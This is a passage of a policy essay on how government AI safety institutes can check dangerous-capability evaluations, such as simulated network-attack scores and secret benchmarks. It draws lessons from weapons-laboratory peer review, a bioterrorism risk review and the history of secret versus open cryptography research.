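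Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four out of ten attempts failed because the prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py". Agents could still solve the affected tasks in other ways, so nobody knows how much the faults lowered the scores.

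If another institute had rerun the task with the misnamed file, it would have reproduced the low score, and the agreement might have made everyone more confident in that score. The institutes found the fault because they read what the agents had done.

Publication helped expose a different kind of mistake. The models also had a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. In the report's statistical analysis, higher temperatures reduced the success of Model E but not Model F. The summary of key findings reverses the two models. Any careful reader can notice the contradiction and see from the detailed analysis that the summary is probably wrong. A policymaker who had only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

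Two of the institutes have since tried to rebuild a test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Korean and Singaporean institutes agreed on 12 office tasks, such as preparing a new employee's handover, and on the main features of the agent and the scoring criteria. Each then built its own test environment. In both, another language model played the user, but the Korean agent had to call the simulated user as a tool, whereas Singapore's software alternated turns between agent and user. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

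The institutes deliberately kept these differences to see whether the environment affected the findings. A conclusion that holds in both environments is more believable. But when two scores differ, this design cannot isolate the cause, because many things differed at once. The institutes reduced one source of disagreement by writing narrow yes-or-no criteria. For example, their judges decided whether an email contained any passwords for software services, rather than whether it contained anything sensitive.

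Agencies with secret tests could use the same approach by agreeing on a threat model and a scoring rule, with each agency building its own tasks and not showing them to the others. A leak at one agency would then spoil only that agency's test.

### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

A reader can sometimes judge how uncertain a result is from the number of attempts, without seeing any of the tasks. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a person about 20 hours. It reports that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 out of 10 attempts, while the later checkpoint finished it in 6 out of 10.

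The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a success rate from a small number of attempts. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 it runs from about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 from about 31% to 83%. (It is somewhat narrower than the exact interval behind the range quoted earlier for Weir.)

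The ranges overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To distinguish reliably between true success rates of 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. The later checkpoint probably was better, but the best evidence is its result on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and which no model had completed before.

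This calculation needs only two numbers, the successes and the attempts. An agency that published "6 of 10" instead of "60%" or "exceeds the threshold" would tell readers how much weight to put on the result while revealing almost nothing about the network. But the interval covers only chance variation between attempts on that network. It leaves out the between-laboratory term and the possibility that other networks are harder.

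### Linking two secret tests

Two institutions with different secret tests cannot compare their raw scores, because one test may be easier. They can partly solve this problem by both running the same fixed AI models, called reference models.

Suppose institutes A and B each have 100 secret tasks, and both test the same three reference models and then a new one.

| Model | Score at A | Score at B |
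|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 20 | 35 |
| Reference model 2 | 40 | 55 |
| Reference model 3 | 60 | 75 |
| New model | 70 | 80 |

Every reference model scored 15 points higher on B's test than on A's, so B's score of 80 for the new model is equivalent to 65 on A's scale. A scored the new model at 70. After the adjustment, A's result is therefore 5 points higher than B's, although B's raw score was 10 points higher than A's.

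Even these 5 points are within sampling error. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points for a score of 70 and 4.0 for a score of 80, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.1 points and a 95% margin of error of about 12. The true margin may be somewhat wider, because the institutes also have to estimate the 15-point offset from a limited number of tasks.

The method assumes a constant offset, which cannot hold exactly across the whole scale because a model that scored 90 at A would need 105 at B. Item response theory, which CAISI uses to put models on one scale, avoids this problem by assuming a constant difference in log-odds. On that assumption, the new model's 70 at A predicts about 82 at B instead of 85, and the unexplained difference shrinks from 5 points to about 2. The three reference models fit both assumptions well, so the data cannot show which is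 right.

The new model also scored above every reference model, so the comparison is an extrapolation. Dangerous-capability tests will often have this problem because the models that matter most are the strongest so far. After each test, the institutes could add the new model to the reference set if the developer let both of them keep it.

Both tests must also measure much the same ability. If A's tasks mostly involve finding flaws in software and B's mostly involve moving through a network, the scores of three ordinary models might still differ by a steady 15 points between the tests. A new model that is unusually good at finding flaws would then score better on A than its result on B predicts, and the institutes might mistake a real difference in ability for a measurement error. Finally, both institutes need the same version of each reference model, consistent settings and confidence that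 no developer has trained on either test.

Open-weight models make the best references because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. They also let an agency run the comparison without the developer's knowledge. To link their tests, the agencies need to exchange only the eight scores in the table, and neither has to reveal a task. They may still decide that the scores are classified, but then two cleared agencies can at least make the comparison privately. (An unclassified companion test, which ranks models as a classified one does, would rely on similar reasoning.)

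CAISI already links tests on a larger scale. Its comparison of American and Chinese models drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some with hidden tasks.

### Joint tests by the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes published the results of two joint tests in late 2024, first in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and then in a December report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the British institute's description of "separate but complementary tests" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so "joint" did not mean that both institutes had taken the same measurements. Complementary tests cover more ground, and if both raise the same concern about a model, they support each other. But the between-laboratory term cannot be estimated from different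 tests without common reference models, and a fault in one institute's tests might not show up in the other's results.

In July 2026, the same two institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, this time with shared results. They used the British network simulation and ExploitBench, which NIST describes as a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The assessment was an exception to the reported June halt to CAISI's public assessments.

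Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Because these other models served as references, another laboratory could run Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on its own simulation and check whether they rank in the same order. It should not expect the same gap between their scores. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, so the gap between steps 11 and 17 may represent less ability than an equal gap later in the simulation.

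### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best published cases for studying what outsiders can check and what they have to trust. Anyone can download the models without asking a developer for access.

The first report, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. It found that they trailed American models in performance, security, cost and adoption. Outsiders could rerun the public benchmarks and try the common jailbreak, but they had to trust the results of the privately built benchmarks. In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Other laboratories could test that ranking with any reasonable set of benchmarks, since the claim does not depend on one scale.

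The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, allows a closer look because it gives a score for every benchmark. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Subject | Source of the tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
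|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | Public | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | OpenAI's benchmark | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Competition problems | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Competition problems | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Competition problems | 94% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | CAISI's selection from a university platform | 46% | 32% |
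| PortBench | Programming | CAISI, not public | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | ARC Prize Foundation, not public | 63% | 46% |

Opus 4.6 averages 87% on the first six benchmarks and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88%. On the last three, the averages are 56% and 41%. An outsider who could rerun only the first six would agree with DeepSeek about this comparison. CAISI's less favorable conclusion depends largely on the other three, two of which use tasks that outsiders cannot see.

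The conclusion may still be right. Both models score above 90% on all the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. The last three benchmarks are harder and may distinguish between strong models better for that reason alone. DeepSeek's training data might also have included material from the older public tests. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone, but testing both models on hard public tasks written after the release of DeepSeek's model could help.

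Some of the three benchmarks are easier for outsiders to check than others. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and could rerun them, though it would have to allow for CAISI's different way of averaging the scores. Researchers could test models on their own selection of hacking challenges from the platform CAISI used, which Arizona State University runs. CAISI used 285 difficult challenges, but it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset and estimated the 32% score statistically, so a full run would be a useful check. No one else can rerun PortBench until CAISI releases the tasks or lets another laboratory run them.

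CAISI reports that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them for their results. This protects against favouring tests on which a Chinese model does badly, but the protection would be stronger if CAISI had published the list beforehand so that readers could confirm it. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot had already discussed registering experiments in advance.

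The report does give outsiders a good start on rerunning the evaluation. It lists the graphics chips, agent program and token budgets, and notes that CAISI used the developer's recommended settings. As with GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced a score the developer had reported, this time on GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI's finding on cost is easier to check than the eight-month lag because it uses none of the non-public tasks and the report gives the token prices behind it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 from this comparison for technical reasons, which left no non-public tasks in it.

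## Can peer review work among people with clearances?

Outsiders have to trust CAISI's scores on its non-public benchmarks, but a second team with access to the tasks could check them. A team with clearances could check a classified test in the same way. Peer review needs competent people who did not do the work, have enough access to find its faults and are free to report them, but it doesn't need publication. American nuclear weapons designers have reviewed one another's secret work for decades, and their record is the best evidence that a closed group can catch its own mistakes.

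### A classified scientific community

Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how scientists at the US national laboratories accepted Cold War secrecy for practical and patriotic reasons and built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist with a clearance could therefore present a result to critics at other laboratories. The same structure may have let a small group judge most of the work.

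Many weapons scientists interviewed for an account hosted by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, felt cut off from mainstream research once they joined classified projects. Some said that academic colleagues refused to send early drafts of papers to people who did secret work.

In 2013, cybersecurity researchers got a journal that only people with US clearances can read or publish in, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE). One of its editors, William Martin, worked at the NSA, the agency that now leads the classified AI benchmark. Martin and his colleagues had argued that the lack of a peer-reviewed outlet "impedes the quality and progression of sensitive science", as Malakoff (2013) reports in *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away*. They promised an editorial board with members from inside and outside government, and asked authors for unclassified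 titles and abstracts that could appear in public indexes.

The NSA later released the tables of contents of the first three volumes in response to a freedom-of-information request. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, the agency had blacked out many of the titles, including one that a public report by the Government Accountability Office had already cited. Outsiders can't judge from titles how strict the reviewers were, but the journal shows that people at the NSA saw the need for peer review of secret cyber research long before the agency began to benchmark AI models.

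### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts. Until 1992, designers could check their predictions by setting off a weapon. After the United States stopped nuclear explosive tests that year, Los Alamos and Livermore came to depend on computer simulations, smaller experiments and each other's criticism.

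A National Academies committee estimated in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of the reviews are internal, roughly a quarter involve people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter include people from outside it, such as academics, military customers or staff of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The figures are approximate because the laboratories counted differently.

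Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and physics models, so agreement between their predictions is meaningful evidence. When their predictions differ, they try to find out why. The two laboratories had long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state, which relates properties such as its pressure, density and temperature. They settled some of these differences and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations by examining where each laboratory's approach failed to fit the data.

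Since 2008 the laboratories have also had a formal procedure, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. For example, if Livermore is responsible for a warhead, its director chooses questions about the warhead's safety, reliability or effectiveness and puts them to a team at Los Alamos. That team analyses the warhead with its own models and simulation tools and reports directly to the Livermore director. Livermore's designers respond, and the director uses both accounts in an annual letter assessing the weapon.

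No funding depends on the outcome, and some current and former directors told the committee that the process works because neither laboratory wins or loses. In an earlier competition to design a "reliable replacement warhead", each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA, which oversees the laboratories. The criticism improved both designs, but the laboratories still resented the episode in 2015. The committee recommended that competing teams answer technical criticism among themselves before presenting results to potential users.

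### What the reviewers caught

In the committee's most telling example, Sandia staff made a mathematical error about a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a warhead, and several in-house reviews missed it. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the error, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

Los Alamos and Livermore also disagreed about how much ageing affects a warhead's plutonium core. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested an approach that improved the laboratories' understanding, and both adopted it.

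The committee warned that a panel of insiders may be too close to a programme to notice its subtle weaknesses. Adding more insiders does little to help. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 30% chance of noticing an ordinary mistake, but that 40% of all mistakes rest on an assumption every insider shares, so no insider will notice them. Ten insiders working independently would miss about 3% of the ordinary mistakes and all of the others, or 42% overall. Adding an eleventh insider would reduce this to 41%. Adding an outsider instead, with a 30% chance of noticing either kind of mistake, would reduce it to 29%.

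The committee judged peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust" overall but also found weaknesses. Except for major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite or how to deal with the findings. Sandia's guidance called for outside experts, but its component reviews seldom included any. Reviewers' findings did not always lead to action. In one case, a review was not rigorous enough to persuade a production team to pay for a fix. In others, the Air Force or Navy did not adopt the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost.

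The committee looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there have been no nuclear explosive tests since 1992, and a simulation error that every reviewer missed might still be undiscovered. The committee also relied heavily on examples that the laboratories supplied. But the Sandia case is hard to dismiss, because it includes a specific error, a failure by insiders and a correction.

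Some of the benefit of peer review comes before the review itself. Designers who have to explain their work redo their calculations. The committee thought the designers were more likely than the reviewers to notice mistakes in the design, and suggested that this might be the greatest benefit of review. Evaluators who must defend an AI test to a knowledgeable rival would have the same reason to reread their transcripts.

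### Errors in a bioterrorism assessment

Outside reviewers were much harsher about a 2006 Department of Homeland Security assessment that ranked biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. The assessment used an event tree, which divides an attack into steps such as choosing a target, choosing an agent, producing it and releasing it. Analysts assign probabilities to the possibilities at each step and multiply them along each path through the tree. A diagram reproduced by the National Academies shows that a partly separate model estimated the consequences.

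The reviewers reported in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results. They also considered the probability models needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support, and they raised more basic questions about how the department should model terrorists' behaviour.

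Adding steps to an event tree makes it look more thorough, but each step adds another guess, so excess detail can hide how little the analysts know. Suppose a path through the tree has ten steps, and each probability could be wrong by a factor of two. If every error went in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, it would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√10, or 9.

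Terrorists also react to what governments do. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, attackers may switch to another. An event tree that keeps the same probabilities will then overstate how much the vaccine has improved safety. A threat model for an AI test can go out of date in the same way.

The Department of Homeland Security contested the review in a written response to a draft, complaining that some recommendations about the scope of its assessments were far outside the committee's task of reviewing methods. It attached a poll of experts in risk and decision analysis, a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies about the committee's conclusion that the government should discard the 2006 assessment, and a file named "AllegedMathematicalErrors". The file's name suggests that the department did not accept all the mistakes. Readers without access to the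 calculations can't easily settle such a dispute, so a cleared referee would have been useful.

The reviewers based their interim report entirely on briefings because, according to the National Academies, the department had not made the assessment available in time. The department later noted that many key recommendations in the final report were the same as the interim ones or only slightly broader. Briefings were evidently enough for the reviewers to question the general approach, but reviewers cannot find arithmetic mistakes in briefings that omit the calculations.

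The bioterrorism case does not show that secrecy caused the mistakes, since published risk models contain mistakes too. It also differs from the weapons laboratories in several ways at once. The weapons designers had a rival team, decades of test data and a physical object to study, while the bioterrorism analysts were predicting what hostile people would do, with few past attacks to learn from. The cases suggest that closed review works better when reviewers have an independent method, something real to check it against, full access to the work and little to fear from disagreeing.

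### Does the NSA have a Livermore?

Executive Order 14409 directs several departments to help build one classified benchmark but does not require anyone to build a competing one. CAISI would be the nearest American equivalent of a second laboratory, since it already evaluates models' cyber capabilities. UK AISI has its own simulated networks and could fill the role the British reviewer had at Sandia.

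An arrangement modelled on the weapons laboratories would be fairly simple. The NSA Director would choose a model that scored close to the threshold and ask CAISI or UK AISI to assess the same version with its own tasks and harness. The second team would report directly to the Director, and the NSA's team would respond in writing.

Such teams would have to avoid becoming too similar. Observers of the weapons laboratories worried that shared codes and staff who moved between laboratories could weaken the independence of their reviews. For AI evaluators, a common harness makes scores easier to compare but also gives every team the same bugs. Each team could run each model once with common settings, to link the teams' scales, and once with its preferred harness.

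AI evaluators have one large advantage over weapons designers, because they can run the system they are testing. The NSA can let a model attack a simulated network hundreds of times without breaking a treaty or damaging anything. In this respect the NSA is more like Sandia, which can test its components, than Los Alamos. But these runs show only how well the model does in the simulation. A supervised attack on a real network, with the owner's consent, would be a better check. If models that did well in the simulation also got further into the real network, reviewers would have evidence that the simulation scores measured something useful.

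The government may already have some evidence of this kind, since an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, but one network would be a small sample. For biological and nuclear threats, evaluators cannot safely stage the real event, so reviewers would have to rely on trials of individual steps and on expert judgement about attackers. Those reviews would probably resemble the bioterrorism assessment more than a warhead review.

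Good documentation matters more when staff leave. The National Academies committee expected that within about a decade, no one on staff at the two design laboratories would have hands-on experience of weapons design or testing. It wanted the laboratories to write down how to conduct a review, including what they had learned from the years of explosive tests. The agencies running the AI benchmark could lose such knowledge much sooner if a few engineers left for industry. They could check their records by giving a file to cleared engineers who had never met its authors and asking them to reproduce an old score. If the engineers had to ask the authors for a missing setting, the agencies would need to add it to the file.

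Dissent may be the hardest condition to meet. A Los Alamos reviewer who criticises a Livermore assessment works for a different laboratory and reports to the person who asked for the criticism. An NSA analyst who thinks the benchmark understates a model's abilities would have to challenge a test their own agency leads and a verdict its Director will give. The officials the Director must consult could object, but the order's public text does not entitle them to the tasks or transcripts. The agency could reduce the problem by letting reviewers attach a written dissent to any determination. Later reviewers could then compare the dissent with what the model turned out to do.

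A thorough review also takes longer than the 30 days of early access that the order allows. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams of weapons scientists re-examined every component of one warhead, the W76. The laboratories later replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The NSA could likewise split the work into a long review of the benchmark between model releases and a short check of the settings and transcripts each time it tests a model.

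### Research centres as assessors

In a paper that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term research for a government sponsor and are typically run by universities or non-profit organisations.

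Liu suggests four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu argues they therefore have no stake in whether a particular model receives the government's designation.

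The proposal would put qualified people between the developer and the agency that makes the decision. If a centre found that a misconfigured machine had blocked every attack, it could report this before the NSA Director relied on the score. The federal agencies would still make the final decision. (Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, but this concerns access more than measurement.)

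How much the centres could catch depends on what they assess. A centre that only reran the NSA's tasks on each new model would mostly find mistakes in the set-up. It could catch more by reviewing the benchmark itself, including the threat model and the choice of threshold. Building a second benchmark would be the strongest check but would cost the most. Liu compares the scheme to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service and government officials authorise its use. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a company can argue that an assessor has misread them, which a developer could not do with a classified threshold.

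The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors three of the four, and the NSA, which is part of that department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. An assessor that depends on the NSA for most of its work has a reason to judge the NSA's benchmark leniently, even if nobody asks it to.

Research centres that share a funder can still review each other honestly. Los Alamos and Livermore are both federally funded research centres sponsored by the NNSA, yet they can check each other because they have separate staff and methods, long experience of competing, and directors who ask for criticism. The Defense Department could try to create similar conditions by appointing two centres instead of one, guaranteeing their funding for several years and having each build its own tasks. It could exclude the centre that the NSA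 sponsors, or choose an Energy Department laboratory as one of the two. The assessors could also send their reports to the NSA and the National Cyber Director at the same time, so that the NSA could not quietly shelve a finding it disliked.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Time is probably the bigger difficulty, because the two assessments might not fit into 30 days if the centre began only after the NSA had finished. The centre and the NSA could work at the same time, which would also prevent the centre from seeing the NSA's answer before reaching its own.

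### The limits of open review

Closed review looks worse against an ideal version of open science than against open AI safety research as it is practiced. In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about weaknesses in AI safety research, including a lack of rigorous peer review. Much of this research appears online before any independent expert has checked it, and AI developers produce a good deal of it.

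Public access also lets people check a test without making anyone responsible for doing so. The programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit revealed how many were flawed. At the weapons laboratories, people are responsible for organising each review, attending it and answering the findings. An agency that assigned and paid two cleared reviewers for every task could well find more mistakes than an open field where everyone assumes someone else has checked.

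Some sensitive work never reaches open reviewers. Malakoff describes how scientists at a US Army laboratory in the 1990s unintentionally created a virus strain that resisted a potential treatment. They destroyed the experiment in an autoclave and apparently never considered publishing it. Over five years, the American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals received 16,000 manuscripts, of which only six raised concerns about misuse. Dangerous results may be rare, but scientists may also be keeping them to themselves. A classified journal would at least give scientists a way to have such work reviewed and recorded.

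Unclassified research is also difficult to share with selected reviewers only. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two studies of a modified H5N1 bird flu virus without key details of the methods, which "responsible" scientists could receive separately. Sharing the details selectively proved impractical and legally impossible, and both papers appeared in full. Security clearances solve part of this problem by giving agencies an established way to decide who may see sensitive work.

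Clearance requirements also force agencies to decide in advance whose knowledge might be useful. The specialist who helped with ageing plutonium came from nuclear fuel research, where few people would have started looking for a weapons expert. In an open field, such a person can read a paper, notice a mistake and write to the authors without an invitation, but a closed programme has to find that person first and then wait for the clearance.

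## What happened when cryptography was studied both in secret and in the open?

Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, lets us compare secret work with open work. We can't do that for the weapons laboratories' secret reviews, because civilians don't publish warhead designs. Academics and government mathematicians have studied the same ciphers since the 1970s, and governments have since declassified enough of the secret work to show who found what first. Cryptography also involves the same American institutions as AI evaluation. NIST issues the US government's civilian cryptographic standards, and the NSA has advised NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, on many of them.

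The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from a weak standard if nobody else knows about the weakness. It has a similar double interest in AI models that find software flaws.

### Where secret research was ahead

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data from its cash machines. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the government published the whole algorithm, but the designers kept their reasons for the design secret after talks with the NSA. Many outsiders suspected a trap door, perhaps in the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each turn six bits into four.

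The designers were in fact hiding their knowledge of an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and predicts how the difference will spread through the cipher's 16 rounds. The secret key cancels out of the difference going into each table, so the attacker can make this prediction without knowing the key. If the predicted pattern occurs often enough, the attacker can work out the key from the encrypted messages.

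IBM's team knew this by 1974 and chose the tables so that a given input difference would produce any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. The rest of the design ensures that each round involves at least 1.6 tables on average. The 12 rounds that the attacker has to predict therefore involve at least 19 tables, so a pattern survives in at most about one in 4¹⁹, or 275 billion, pairs. The best published version of the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical.

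Two outsiders, Biham and Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, 16 years after IBM's designers had learned to defend against it. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* called it "a new type of cryptanalytic attack". Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, disclosed the design criteria in 1994. He had an obvious interest in defending his own work, but anyone could check his account against the cipher's published tables.

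The NSA's advice on key length was worse. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables but tried to have the key shortened from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 would have. Outside critics objected immediately, because they needed no secret knowledge to see that the key was short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

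IBM's designers also seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi, published in 1993. It breaks DES with about nine trillion messages, which the attacker doesn't have to choose. One of IBM's criteria was that no single output bit of a table should be close to a simple sum of input bits, but Matsui's attack used sums of several output bits, which the criteria did not cover.

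The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, made an even bigger discovery in secret. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. In 1970 James Ellis showed that this was unnecessary in principle. Two of his colleagues then found practical methods. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a method like Cocks's, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997.

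GCHQ's mathematicians built on one another's results, but the agency made little use of those results. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone verify who wrote a message, an idea apparently missing from the GCHQ papers. Engineers around the world then used the public versions of these methods to secure the web.

The third case concerns a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. It should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. NIST published the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA-0) in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 with SHA-1, which differed only by an added rotation of some bits by one place. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw but didn't say what the flaw was. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on SHA-0 that needed about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the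 expected 2⁸⁰. The attack did not work on SHA-1, so the NSA's unexplained fix had been good. Other researchers published an attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency had expected it.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
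| RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | 1995 or earlier | 1998 | At least 3 years |

These gaps may understate the usual lead, because the table can include only discoveries that outsiders eventually made or governments admitted. According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir once challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since the 1970s, and Coppersmith did not answer.

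### What official assurance left out

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting agencies with legal authority decrypt them. The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had published an attack that worked on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds and was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a comparable attack on all 32 rounds, so the experts' conclusion has held up. But the public had not known how small the safety margin was, and a buyer might reasonably prefer a cipher with a larger one.

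An outsider found a flaw in another part of the system before the cipher was declassified. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a prototype device containing the secret cipher. Each device sent a data field that would let agencies recover the key, and the receiving device checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, typically after about 65,000 attempts, and then talk without the agencies being able to listen.

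The most damaging case was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. A point on such a curve can be multiplied by a whole number to give another point. This is easy to do, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

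- It outputs the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, without the first 16 bits.
- It replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *e* and set *P* = *eQ*. The output would look random to anyone who didn't know *e*, but an eavesdropper who did could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover *sQ*. Multiplying that by *e* gives *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output.

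The NSA supplied the points and did not show how it had chosen them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that a back door of this kind was possible. They could not show that anyone had one, because nobody can calculate *e* from *P* and *Q*. A public procedure for generating the points could have removed the doubt.

Public scrutiny by outsiders had found the problem in only 14 months, but NIST kept the generator in its standard for years and acted only after secret documents leaked. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC, announced in 2014 that it would remove the generator, and published the revised standard in 2015.

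Attackers other than the NSA could also exploit the generator. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator. Whoever replaced it could have chosen a new *Q* for which they knew *e*.

### The open competition and the reforms

NIST had already used an open process to choose a cipher. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for DES, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and required designers to publish their reasoning. Fifteen candidates entered in 1998, and the competitors spent the next two years attacking one another's designs. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where the company presented it.

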